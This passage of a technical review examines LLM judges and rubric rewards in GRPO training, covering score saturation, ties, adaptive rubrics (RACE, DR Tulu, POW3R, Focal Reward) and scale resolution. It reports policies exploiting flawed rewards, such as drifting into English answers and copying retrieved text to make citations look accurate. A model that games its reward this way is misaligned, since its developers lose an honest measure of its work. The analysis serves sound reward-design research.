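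Several checks suggest that the gains with the joint judge were real. On the challenge set, two newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, also rated a variant of this policy well above the starting policy. Yang and colleagues listed 1,414 difficulties that experts had pointed out in the challenge sentences, and used DeepSeek-v4-Pro to check whether the policy's reasoning dealt with each one correctly. The share handled correctly rose from 46.5% to 59.9%. DeepSeek-v4-Pro was given only the reasoning, so polished wording in the translation could not have affected the result.

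### Whether saturation caused the collapse

Yang and colleagues attribute the failure of pointwise rewards to saturation. Saturation explains why a policy would stop improving, but not why it would learn to answer in English instead of the requested language. For training to teach it that, English answers must at some point have scored higher.

Early in training, the judge's ratings may still have varied and favoured fluent English. Once most answers were in English and most ratings were near the top, there may have been few differences left that could pull the policy back. The published curves fit this account but do not establish it, because they show the average reward and not the number of groups in which every answer got the same rating. If every group had the ratings 10, 10, 9 and 9, the average would be 9.5 and every group would still contribute a gradient. The joint judge's rewards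 climbed more slowly and stayed away from the ceiling, but its scores are relative to the group, so their average need not rise when the policy improves.

The Bradley–Terry run is another reason for doubt. Its decimal rewards rarely tie exactly, yet the policy also answered in English when it should not have, and its score on the English-to-Chinese part of the challenge set fell from 74.3 to 66.9. The failure therefore does not require a coarse scale, although the damage was far smaller than with the pointwise judge.

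The Bradley–Terry failure also depended on the policy. In another set of runs, the policy translated without written reasoning and had first been trained on all the languages instead of only Chinese and English. In these runs, the Bradley–Terry reward raised the score for the seven languages from 75.3 to 78.2, almost as high as the joint judge's 78.9. The score again collapsed with the pointwise judge, this time to 7.1.

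CometKiwi and BLEURT, two established scoring models for translation, also score each translation independently of the other candidates, and both improved the policy in every translation direction. BLEURT has the advantage of comparing each answer with a human translation in the right language, while CometKiwi uses no reference. Of the four rewards that scored answers one at a time, only the one from the pointwise judge led to a collapse this large. That judge gave whole-number scores, was trained on generous labels, and wrote out its reasoning about a single answer, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these features.

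Yang and colleagues give the GRPO formula with per-group scaling in their main text, but their appendix suggests that the translation runs did not use this scaling. They removed the division by the standard deviation when they trained the joint judge, and they describe the translation setup as largely the same. They also shrank the translation rewards to a range from 0 to 0.1 to reduce the gradient, a change that would have had almost no effect with per-group scaling.

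Without per-group scaling, nearly equal scores produce small advantages. If the pointwise judge gives 10, 10, 10 and 9, the rewards are 0.1 three times and 0.09, and the largest advantage in magnitude is −0.0075. If the joint judge rates the same translations 10, 8, 5 and 2, the largest is −0.0425, more than five times as large. Part of the joint judge's benefit may come from these wider gaps. With per-group scaling, the difference between the two judges could be smaller, or at least take another form. The setup also had an extra term that reinforces answers with positive advantages. Like the advantages, this term is zero when all four ratings are equal.

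### The best of a bad group

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, in joint rating, the judge may give a high score to the best translation in a group even when all of them are poor. They suggest adding a measure of absolute quality.

GRPO subtracts the group mean from each score, which removes the absolute level. But a judge that scores the answers together also sets the gaps between their scores. If it gives four bad translations 10, 6, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 9, 9 and 9, the best one gets an advantage of +4.5 instead of +0.75. Without per-group scaling, the larger advantage pushes the policy six times as hard towards a translation that is only less bad than the others.

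The protection against wrong-language answers has a similar limit. If the prompt asks for German, one German answer makes three English ones look wrong by contrast. If all four are in English, the joint judge can still flag them all as wrong, but whichever it scores highest is rewarded anyway. The method works best if it stops the drift early, while some answers are still in the requested language.

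Group size is another constraint, since the judge was trained on at most four candidates and may rank larger groups less accurately. The judge uses a moderate amount of compute, because one written comparison replaces four separate ones, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons would need many more. Scorers such as CometKiwi, which output only a number, use less.

### The same scale in different hands

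Gemini's saturation rates were higher than DeepSeek-R1's under both methods, which suggests that the choice of judge matters as much as the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer comparison because its four judges received the same instructions and graded the same solutions to research-level maths problems. Each problem had one solution by a human expert and nine by language models, and five of the ten were wrong. The instructions reserved a 10 for complete and rigorous solutions and a 1 or 2 for those with major flaws.

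Scores from two judges in Alibaba's Qwen3 family piled up near 10, especially those from the larger judge. Two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI used most of the scale. Half the solutions were wrong, so the quality of the answers cannot explain the difference.

The generous judges were still useful. Son and colleagues measured how often a correct solution outscored a wrong one, counting ties as half. The larger Qwen3 judge scored 69.5%, and the two GPT-OSS judges scored 69.0% and 71.4%. But these figures use 64 ratings per solution. An average of that many ratings can distinguish a solution that gets a 10 nearly every time from one that gets a 10 somewhat less often, whereas a single rating would often be 10 for both. The Qwen3 judge's frequent 10s would therefore hurt a training run that uses one rating per answer more than this comparison suggests.

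Studies of other tasks have found similar differences between judges. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), five judges rated customer-support agents from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and Google's Gemma-4-31B gave the highest average score on each. *OSReward* (2026) examines judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Most accepted nearly everything, including failures, but a few, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude-Haiku, were strict.

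The larger Qwen3 judge was both more generous and more accurate than the smaller one, so stronger models are not always harsher. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), however, had twelve models rate one another's answers and found that those that received better scores tended to give lower ones, with a correlation of −0.69. The paper warns that this does not make the strict judges more accurate.

### Why ratings come out high

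Ratings pile up at the top partly because many answers deserve high marks. In the customer-support study, the judges gave their highest ratings for obeying company rules, which the agents seldom broke.

Judges also overlook what is missing. In *OSReward*, every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as a success, and this made up two-thirds of all errors. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above its average for the problem, and found that 71% skipped steps a reader would need to check the argument. These were all cases that the judge had got wrong and another method had caught, so the percentage is weak evidence about wrong solutions in general. Still, it is consistent with the translation that left "Circuit" out of the court's name, which got full marks until the judge saw it next to a complete version. When a judge sees only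 one fluent answer, it has to identify what is missing without a complete version for comparison.

Judges find it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones as the task gets harder. In the maths study, the gap between the judges' scores for right and wrong solutions shrank sharply on problems that the judging model could rarely solve. Because language models write convincingly, their wrong solutions can look right to a judge that can't work out the answer and has to rely more on how convincing the text looks.

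The numbers on the scale also affect judges' ratings. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and the highest number meant poor, but kept the criteria the same. The study converted the reversed scores back and compared them with the original ratings. It also repeated the original ratings to measure how often each judge disagreed with itself. Reversing the scale caused more disagreement than repetition did in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and test set. On a ten-point scale, Gemma-4-31B matched its original rating 95.6% of the time on repetition, but only 62.3% of the time after the reversal. The study didn't measure the direction of the disagreements, so it doesn't show that the numbers raise ratings.

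In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five small models for random integers to see which numbers they favoured. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers, Gemma the lowest and highest, and Qwen and Mistral tended towards 1. Correcting the models' ratings for these biases improved their agreement with human ratings on several tasks, but not when they rated how helpful an answer was. On that task, most of the models gave a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, even though 4 was the most common human rating. The random-number test had shown little bias towards 3, so a general bias towards certain numbers cannot explain these ratings, and the correction made a 3 even more likely.

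The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may be part of the explanation. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four small models rate translations from 0 to 9 before and after such training. The raw models' scores were spread out, but after the training, scores concentrated around 8 for most language pairs, whether or not human scores were distributed similarly. Even so, agreement with human ratings rose in 24 of 28 combinations of model and language pair, and the four exceptions all involved Gemma. Sato and colleagues suspect that the earlier spread was partly random, because the raw models followed the instructions poorly.

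In both of these studies, the most common score was one step below the top, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) likewise describes a judge that favours 4. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges avoided the extremes and clustered in the middle. These habits produce ties without saturation, because a judge that gives nearly every translation an 8 out of 9 can still give an exceptional one a 9, though it may never do so.

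Rewording the scale may not do much to change how judges distribute their ratings. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changing the rubric's order or the score labels left the overall distribution largely intact for most judges, but the score attached to a reference answer in the prompt shifted the distribution substantially.

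## Rubric scores that stop separating answers as the model improves

A rubric that separates a policy's answers well at the start of training may stop doing so as the policy learns to meet its criteria. Once every answer in a group meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and no longer affects the advantages. A criterion that every answer fails has no effect on the advantages either. When no criterion separates the answers, they all receive the same reward.

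Many criteria fail to separate answers at any given time. *RuACT* (2026) logged 122,768 cases of one criterion applied to one group of answers while training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Every answer met the criterion in 35.7% of the cases and no answer met it in 25.2%, leaving only 39% that could teach the policy anything. In *RARE* (2026), the share of the original criteria on which all eight answers had at some point received full credit kept growing during training, and grew faster towards the end.

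### New rubrics on a fixed schedule

One remedy is to keep writing new rubrics. In *EvoLM* (2026), a language model learns both to answer prompts and to write rubrics that separate answers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, tested this approach with Qwen3-8B in both roles, switching between the roles every 50 steps. A much smaller, fixed judge, Qwen3-1.7B, gives each answer one overall score based on the whole rubric.

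Every 200 steps, Chen and colleagues checked the same 100 prompts.

| Training step | Uniform groups | Rubrics in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

The second half of the run barely improved the average score on five benchmarks, which was 60.8 at step 500 and 61.0 at step 1,000.

These figures fit the idea that the rubrics fell behind the policy, but the evidence is thin. The rise to 44% rests on one checkpoint, and with 100 prompts the standard error is about five points. More rubrics were also malformed at that checkpoint, and a judge with a malformed rubric may have little basis for telling answers apart. *EvoLM* found that, with its main prompt, only 23% of rubrics were valid by step 1,000 when correct format wasn't rewarded, whereas the share stayed at 99% when it was. The share of uniform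 groups also held steady until step 800, so its rise could explain a stall only after that.

Chen and colleagues sorted the uniform groups by score only for their own method, RACE, not for this baseline. Of 32,653 groups from RACE's training, 24.5% were uniform. In 95.5% of these, every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 2.2% every answer scored 0.2 or less. But every answer also scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups, uniform or not. Chen and colleagues conclude that the answers in the uniform groups had met all the criteria. The scores are not enough to confirm this, because the judge gives no separate verdict on each criterion and 0.8 is not full marks.

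### A failed rubric or a policy without variety

When all eight answers in a group get the same score, a sharper rubric might separate them if they differ, but no rubric could rank near copies. RACE sorts each group into one of these two cases.

| Scores | Answers | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Any | Informative | Update the policy |
| Nearly equal | Varied | Failed rubric | Skip the group, save two answers for training the rubric writer |
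| Nearly equal | Similar | Lost diversity | Skip the group |

At the start of training, RACE treats scores as nearly equal if their standard deviation is at most 0.03 or if at least 70% of the pairs are tied. It measures variety in wording by the share of distinct trigrams (three-word sequences), and variety in meaning by the distance between embeddings (numerical representations of the answers). A group has lost diversity only if both are low.

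Both diagnoses can be wrong. The translations offering "25% off" and "75% off" differ by one number, so a group of such sentences could look like lost diversity even though a good rubric would separate them. Conversely, eight solutions to a maths problem can take different routes and all be correct, in which case they should score equally and the rubric doesn't need fixing.

The published cut-off for lost diversity, 5% distinct trigrams, is also doubtful. Eight identical answers can have up to 12.5% distinct trigrams, because each trigram occurs at least eight times. Eight copies of an answer would therefore count as varied unless the answer itself was very repetitive. The paper does not report how many groups received each diagnosis.

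The rule for ties is also too broad at first. If seven answers tie and one differs, 75% of the pairs are tied, so RACE treats the rubric as failed even if it correctly scored one disastrous answer below the rest. The score thresholds adjust during training to keep the share of skipped groups near 20%. Since 24.5% of groups were uniform, this adjustment should gradually have included groups with one odd answer again.

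From each group with a failed rubric, RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The rubric writer later proposes eight new rubrics for the prompt, and the judge scores both saved answers under each. A new rubric earns

$$S = \text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\ 0.05)},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap between the two answers under the old rubric and $m$ is the gap under the new one. The clipping keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the old scores were 0.90 and 0.88, a new rubric that gives 0.90 and 0.86 earns 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. Any gap of 0.05 or more in the same direction earns the full 1, and a gap of 0.05 or more in the opposite direction earns −1.

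This reward relies on the old rubric having ranked the answers correctly. When the old scores were tied, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, and the rubric writer learns to favour that answer for no good reason. Chen and colleagues found gaps between old scores below 0.025 in only 5.23% of the rubric groups they analysed, which is surprisingly low given how many policy groups were uniform.

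RACE also replaces the fixed schedule. A group counts as saturated if its scores have a low spread (initially a standard deviation of at most 0.06) and a high mean. The mean must be high because a group in which every answer fails also has a low spread. When a running average of the share of saturated groups reaches a threshold, initially 40%, training switches to the rubric writer. It returns to the policy when the rubric writer's average reward has almost stopped rising from one five-step window to the next. Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of the run and 21.4 in the second, so the newer rubrics appear to have saturated sooner.

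### What RACE gained

After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 across eight benchmarks of maths, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, and scored higher on all eight. It used 200 rubric updates instead of 500. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge can pick the better answer, its rubrics raised the small judge's score from 46.0 to 49.2. The share of uniform groups stayed between about 22% and 29% throughout training.

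| Version | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| RACE | 73.0 |
| Thresholds fixed at their starting values | 72.1 |
| Target of 10% skipped groups instead of 20% | 71.4 |
| Shorter target lengths for both phases | 71.4 |
| Fixed 50-step phases, groups still sorted | 71.3 |
| No groups skipped in policy updates | 70.8 |
| EvoLM | 71.3 |

Changing one target for skipped groups, or shortening the phases, nearly eliminates RACE's lead over EvoLM. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but took the baseline results from earlier reports, which makes a difference of 1.7 points harder to trust. It is also unclear why skipping groups adds 2.2 points, because groups with identical scores already have zero advantages. Skipping nearly tied groups may have helped, since per-group scaling would have enlarged their small differences.

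*RARE* provides a cleaner test of whether revising a rubric helps. For each of three video production styles, it trained two copies of a checkpoint for 20 more steps on the same data in the same order, one with the old rubric and one with a revised rubric. A separate model, GPT-5.4, rated the results with fixed measures, and the copy trained with the revised rubric scored higher in all three styles. The test covers only one revision per style and a short period of training.

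### A high total with one decisive failure

A rubric can mislead long before all its criteria saturate, because easy criteria such as fluency saturate earlier than hard ones. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asked for role play in the first person. With fixed weights, a fluent, detailed answer ranked highly even though it was not in the first person, because its points for general quality made up for missing the main requirement.

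Suppose a judge rates that answer 9 for fluency, 9 for detail and 2 for first-person framing, and rates a plainer first-person answer 6, 6 and 7. With equal weights, the wrong answer gets the higher total, 20 to 19.

Focal Reward shifts weight towards criteria with room for improvement. It estimates a criterion's saturation $P$, between 0 and 1, from its average score in the group, counting answers with higher total rewards more heavily. It then multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly $(1-P)^2$ and rescales all the weights to keep their sum the same. If saturation is 0.8 for fluency and detail and 0.4 for framing, the three weights change from 1 each to 0.27, 0.27 and 2.45. The first-person answer now wins 20.5 to 9.8.

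Huang and colleagues tested the method on three models and six benchmarks. It beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 combinations, and the average gain for each model was between 1.4 and 2.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the average score over all criteria hid a substantial gain on the hard ones. That average rose only from 8.48 to 8.52 out of 10, but the pass rate on hard criteria, those on which the untrained model had averaged below 5, rose from 39.2% to 47.4%. The pass rate on easy criteria hardly changed.

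Much of this gain depends on updating the weights continually. When Huang and colleagues froze the weights at their first adjusted values, the average on the four general benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 46.0, about the same as with equal weights throughout.

### Weighting criteria by how well they separate answers

Focal Reward gives a large weight to a criterion that every answer fails completely, because it leaves room for improvement, but such a criterion provides no training signal because it cannot separate the answers. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the company Scale AI, instead weights criteria by how much the verdicts on them vary.

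They first sampled answers to 1,300 prompts from two untrained policies. Some 17–26% of the criteria were met by every answer, and another 20–33% were met by none. The weights people had assigned to the criteria were almost unrelated to how well the criteria separated answers, and about half of the most heavily weighted criteria did not separate them at all.

Their method, POW3R, computes the standard deviation $g_j$ of the yes/no verdicts on criterion $j$ across 16 answers, and compares it with $\bar g$, the weighted average for criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or style. The human weight then moves towards a value multiplied by

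$$\alpha_j = \text{clip}\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\ 0.67,\ 1.5\right)$$

If a category has two equally weighted criteria, and all 16 answers meet the first but only eight meet the second, their factors are 0.67 and 1.48. POW3R moves only a fifth of the way toward these factors after each epoch, so the saturated criterion's share of the category falls from 50% to 46% after one epoch and approaches 31% if the verdicts stay the same. Each category keeps the same total weight, so a category with many saturated criteria regains influence through the few that still separate answers.

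This shift widened the spread of rewards by 25–37%. Per-group scaling cancels a uniform widening, but not a change in the balance between criteria. Reweighting can also break accidental ties, like the one between the medical answer in jargon and the answer recommending a drug the patient was allergic to. But as *RuACT* points out, reweighting cannot separate answers using a criterion on which they all get the same verdict.

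POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons, each covering one model and one measure, including all six comparisons of average rubric score. The alternatives included untrained models, an all-or-nothing reward, ordinary fixed weights, and fixed weights with equal totals for each category. On the image-based tasks, POW3R beat ordinary fixed weights by 1.7 to 2.1 points, but equalising the category totals alone produced nearly half of that gain. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tested POW3R independently and measured a gain of 0.9 points over plain GRPO.

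Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The detailed figures come from one model on the image tasks, with a checkpoint every 83 steps. The 2.5 to 4 range is relative to the slower of the two fixed-weight methods at each score. Relative to the faster one, the range is 2 to 3.5.

POW3R's early lead, already present at step 83, is also hard to explain. Each prompt's factors start at 1 and change only after an epoch. Until then, POW3R gives the same rewards as fixed weights with equalised categories. With the published batch settings, 83 steps would cover at most 2,656 of the 8,000 training prompts. Unless an epoch was much shorter than a full pass through the prompts, POW3R's weighting cannot have caused the lead.

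### Retiring criteria and writing new ones

When all the existing criteria are saturated, only new ones can separate the answers. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) combines new criteria with a rule for removing old ones. The DR Tulu model has 8 billion parameters, searches the web and writes long reports with citations.

Before training, another language model uses documents from a web search to write initial criteria for most prompts. These criteria stay in use throughout training. At each training step, the same model reads the policy's latest answers, including its search results, and proposes further criteria. Some reward strengths or facts that the existing criteria miss, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate.

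The judge gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The software then deletes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps the highest-ranked ones up to a limit. For example, if there are eight answers and every score is 0 or 1, a criterion met by four answers has a standard deviation of 0.5 and ranks above one met by seven, which has 0.33. If all eight answers meet an added criterion, its standard deviation is 0 and the software deletes it.

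Keeping the initial criteria provides some protection. They contribute nothing while every answer meets them, but if the policy starts to neglect one, the verdicts differ again and the penalty returns. If a criterion has been deleted, the policy can neglect it without penalty unless the rubric-writing model proposes it again.

Without the added criteria, DR Tulu's average on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. Fixed criteria should become less useful as the model improves, so the widening gap supports the method. But the experiment removed the whole process at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from deleting stale criteria and how much from the new facts in the added ones.

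### The cost of changing the reward

When the rubric changes during training, average rewards from different times are no longer comparable. A reward of 0.7 under a demanding rubric may reflect better answers than 0.8 under an earlier, easier one. In RACE's training, the share of groups with every score at 0.8 or above stayed between 74% and 76%. That could mean the policy and the rubrics improved together or that neither did.

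A developer therefore needs a separate, fixed measure. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps a base set of criteria the same and plots progress on them while other criteria change. Tyagi and colleagues likewise evaluate every model with the same scoring rule, whatever weights they used in training. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better results on their benchmarks.

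The criteria that separate answers also may not be the ones that matter. DR Tulu ranks a minor formatting criterion that half the answers meet above a safety criterion that one answer in eight violates, and it drops the safety criterion first if space runs out. POW3R reduces this risk by starting from human weights and limiting how much they can change. Within a category, a criterion with a weight of 3 can overtake one with a weight of 5, but a criterion with a weight of 2 cannot.

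RACE's rubrics for one maths problem, finding the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, became more specific, which could cause a similar problem. At step 350, the criteria included the substitution $y = 24 - x$ and the formula $A = 24x - x^2$. Such details give the small judge something concrete to check, but a student could lose points for a correct argument from symmetry. By step 700, the rubric had returned to broader criteria.

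Random judging errors can make a poor criterion look especially useful. If the judge cannot assess a criterion and passes or fails answers at random, about half will pass. The standard deviation of the scores will then be close to its maximum of 0.5, so DR Tulu's rule would tend to keep the criterion and POW3R would tend to increase its weight.

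## Coarser and finer scales compared in training

A developer can also change the judge's scoring scale while keeping the same criteria. Two training experiments compared a coarse scale with a scale from 0 to 10. The finer scale did slightly better in the experiment where a judge rated the policy's answers, but much worse in the one where the policy itself gave the ratings.

### Yes/no verdicts and ratings from 0 to 10

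Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions that each came with a rubric. The judge scored each criterion separately, on either a yes/no scale or a whole-number scale from 0 to 10. They used a weak judge (Qwen2.5-3B) and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-20B), which made eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored each trained policy on two test sets, giving 16 comparisons between the scales.

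Even with yes/no verdicts, the total reward can still take ten different values under the medical rubric, whose weights of 5, 3, 2 and −2 allow 16 combinations of verdicts. Uniform groups were therefore rare in this experiment. In the first 80 training steps with yes/no verdicts, 2.6–8.4% of groups were uniform and 26.3–38.0% of answer pairs were tied.

Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven. Ratings can break ties by giving partial credit. For example, the medical answer in jargon and the answer that recommended a dangerous drug both scored 8 points out of 10. If the judge rates the jargon answer 3 out of 10 for plain language instead of giving it no credit, its score rises to 8.6 and the two answers no longer tie. But there was little saturation to reduce in these settings. Even if ratings had removed every uniform group, at most 8.4%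 more groups would have contributed to training.

The finer scale led to a higher mean test score in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with the stronger judge. The overall count is weak evidence for the finer scale, because a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. Each trained policy also appears in two comparisons, so the comparisons are not independent.

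Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between repeated runs. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, one policy scored 0.371 ± 0.021 after training with yes/no verdicts and 0.400 ± 0.071 after training with ratings, where ± marks the standard deviation. The difference is larger than the sum of the two standard deviations in only five comparisons.

| Policy | Judge | Test set | Yes/no | 0–10 | Difference |
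|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | RaR-Science | 0.302 ± 0.003 | 0.333 ± 0.019 | +0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | RaR-Science | 0.334 ± 0.006 | 0.349 ± 0.005 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | HealthBench | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.269 ± 0.003 | +0.008 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | ResearchQA | 0.557 ± 0.007 | 0.589 ± 0.014 | +0.032 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | RaR-Science | 0.516 ± 0.005 | 0.505 ± 0.002 | −0.011 |

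Four of the five results favour ratings, and three of those four come from the stronger judge. In a further test with a 7-billion-parameter model as both policy and judge, ratings scored higher on three of four test sets. These scores are the best across checkpoints and are given without a measure of spread.

### Accuracy, stability and the order of the explanation

The stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its yes/no verdicts in all four of its settings, but the ratings mostly trained better policies. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that more accurate judgments don't always make more useful rewards.

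However, the accuracy figures are hard to compare. Both kinds of judgment are scored against those of three larger models. A yes/no verdict is correct if it matches their majority, while a rating loses 0.1 for each point it differs from their average. If the three models give 10, 10 and 9 and the judge gives 8, the rating's accuracy is 0.83. A yes would have scored 1, though it expresses much the same opinion.

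The same arithmetic inflates the measured stability of ratings. In seven of the eight settings, repeated calls agreed more closely on ratings than on yes/no judgments. If a judge wavers at random between yes and no on a borderline criterion, two calls agree half the time. If it wavers between 4 and 6, measured agreement averages 90%, but the ratings are no better at putting two borderline answers in a consistent order.

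The prompts also differed in that the yes/no prompt asked the judge to explain before deciding, while the published rating prompt lists the score before the explanation. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that yes/no judging led to the best test scores in 12 of 16 cases when the verdict came first, against three when the explanation came first. Comparing their published scores for ratings with those for verdict-first yes/no judging is therefore a fairer test of the two scales.

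| Judge | Ratings ahead of yes/no, explanation first | Ratings ahead of yes/no, verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

With the order matched, the finer scale never helped with the weak judge and nearly always helped with the strong one. Most of these differences are again within the spread of the runs, but the split between the judges is clearer than in the original comparison. One would expect this split if only the stronger judge could use the extra numbers sensibly.

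### When the trained model gives the ratings

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to check solutions to coding and maths questions. The model reads a question with two candidate solutions, one right and one wrong, and rates its confidence in each. On the coarse scale it can answer −2, −1, 1 or 2, where −2 means "very confident that the response is incorrect".

A program, not a judge, computes the reward here. It first identifies the right solution by running the code against test cases or comparing the maths answer with the known result. It then takes the policy's rating of the right solution, subtracts the policy's rating of the wrong one, and converts the difference into a reward.

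| Rating of right solution minus rating of wrong one | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 0, −1 or −2 | −1 |
| −3 or −4 | −2 |

If the policy rates the right solution 2 and the wrong one −1, the difference is 3 and the reward is 1. If it rates both 1, the difference is 0 and the reward is −1, the same as for a mild mistake. The sixteen possible pairs of ratings map to four rewards. An unusable answer also gets −2.

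The scale comparison used CoRPO, a variant of GRPO whose baseline is the group's mean reward or a fixed pass mark, whichever is higher. With the pass mark at 0, a wrong judgment cannot get a positive advantage for being the least bad in its group. The change does not affect groups in which every reward is 1, and the training software discarded all groups with identical rewards anyway.

Garg and colleagues compared this four-point scale with a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10. They trained the policy on coding problems and used maths problems to test whether its skill carried over. In the table, mean@16 is the average share of 16 attempts in which the policy ranked the right solution higher, and pass@16 is the share of problems on which it did so at least once in 16 attempts.

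| Scale | Coding, mean@16 | Coding, pass@16 | Maths, mean@16 | Maths, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1, 2 | 56% | 83% | 53% | 82% |
| 0 to 10 | 37% | 85% | 50% | 82% |

The coarse scale raised the coding average by 19 points. The drop in pass@16 is about four of the 196 coding problems. Pass@16 is also an odd measure for a choice between two solutions, since random guessing would almost always be right at least once in 16 attempts.

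The 37% is also strange, because a model that picked two numbers from 0 to 10 at random would rate the right solution higher 45% of the time. The lower score suggests many ties or unusable answers. Garg and colleagues suspect that small amounts of partial credit made the gradients vanish. They give the rule for converting differences into rewards only for the four-point scale, and they cannot have used the same rule for the finer scale, where differences run up to 10, because it would count anything above 4 as an unusable answer. The reward formula therefore changed along with the number of labels.

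This evidence is indirect for judge scales. It shows that a model can learn better when it expresses its confidence on a four-level scale and a program rewards it in broad categories, but not that a separate judge would give a policy better feedback by scoring on a four-point scale.

### More labels than distinguishable levels

The two results are compatible if we distinguish the nominal resolution, which is the number of labels on the scale, from the effective resolution, which is the number of quality levels the judge can consistently tell apart. The prompt sets the nominal resolution, while the effective resolution depends on the judge, the task and how the developer asks for the score. Adding labels helps only if the judge can consistently tell apart more quality levels than the old scale could represent.

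Suppose four answers are equally good, and the judge would give each about 89 on a 100-point scale, give or take two points. On a ten-point scale, all four correctly get the same score, 9. On the 100-point scale, two rounds of rating might go as follows.

| Answer | First rating | Advantage | Second rating | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | +1.26 | 88 | −0.63 |
| B | 88 | −0.63 | 90 | +0.63 |
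| C | 90 | +0.63 | 87 | −1.26 |
| D | 87 | −1.26 | 91 | +1.26 |

The tie rate has fallen from 100% to 0%, and the group now produces a full-sized update because per-group scaling amplifies the noise. But five of the six pairs reverse order when the judge rates them again, so a developer who watched only the tie rate would mistake this for an improvement.

The number of distinguishable levels can be estimated from the noise. If the judge's ratings of an answer scatter around their long-run average with a standard deviation of $s$, and the errors are independent and bell-shaped, two answers whose averages differ by $d$ come out in the right order with probability

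$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 8$ on a 100-point scale, a two-point difference comes out right 57% of the time, hardly better than a coin. A ten-point difference comes out right 81% of the time. To reach 95%, the averages have to be almost 19 points apart, so the whole scale has room for about six such levels.

A coarse scale hides noise in the middle of each category but concentrates it at the boundaries. An answer that averages 85 would get an 8 about half the time and a 9 the other half. If the other three answers in its group consistently get a 9, it receives an advantage of −1.73 each time it gets an 8. Answers that average 94 and 86 both round to 9, which loses a difference the judge could detect fairly reliably.

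A judge's effective resolution can change a lot even when its labels stay the same. Zhang and colleagues had their weak judge give yes/no verdicts on all criteria in one call, instead of using a separate call for each criterion. The judge gave yes verdicts more often, and the share of uniform groups on science questions rose from 2.6% to 33.8% for one policy and from 4.7% to 25.3% for the other. The first policy's score on RaR-Science fell from 0.516 to 0.494.

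More ties are not always harmful, though. When the stronger judge gave verdicts on one policy's medical answers without explanation, the share of uniform groups rose from 6.2% to 38.8% and the tie rate doubled to 69.4%. Test scores barely changed, moving from 0.261 to 0.262 and from 0.321 to 0.323. The tie figures come from one run per setting, but this case suggests that the tie rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a scale.

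### Which numbers judges use

Judges often leave much of a fine scale unused. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100, a scale meant to reduce ties. Most ratings fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at 90 and 95, and almost none were below 60. If a judge with the noise from the example above used only those top 30 points, its ratings could distinguish two or three levels. The essay graders in *CBEval* (2024) tended to give multiples of 5, most often 65 out of 100.

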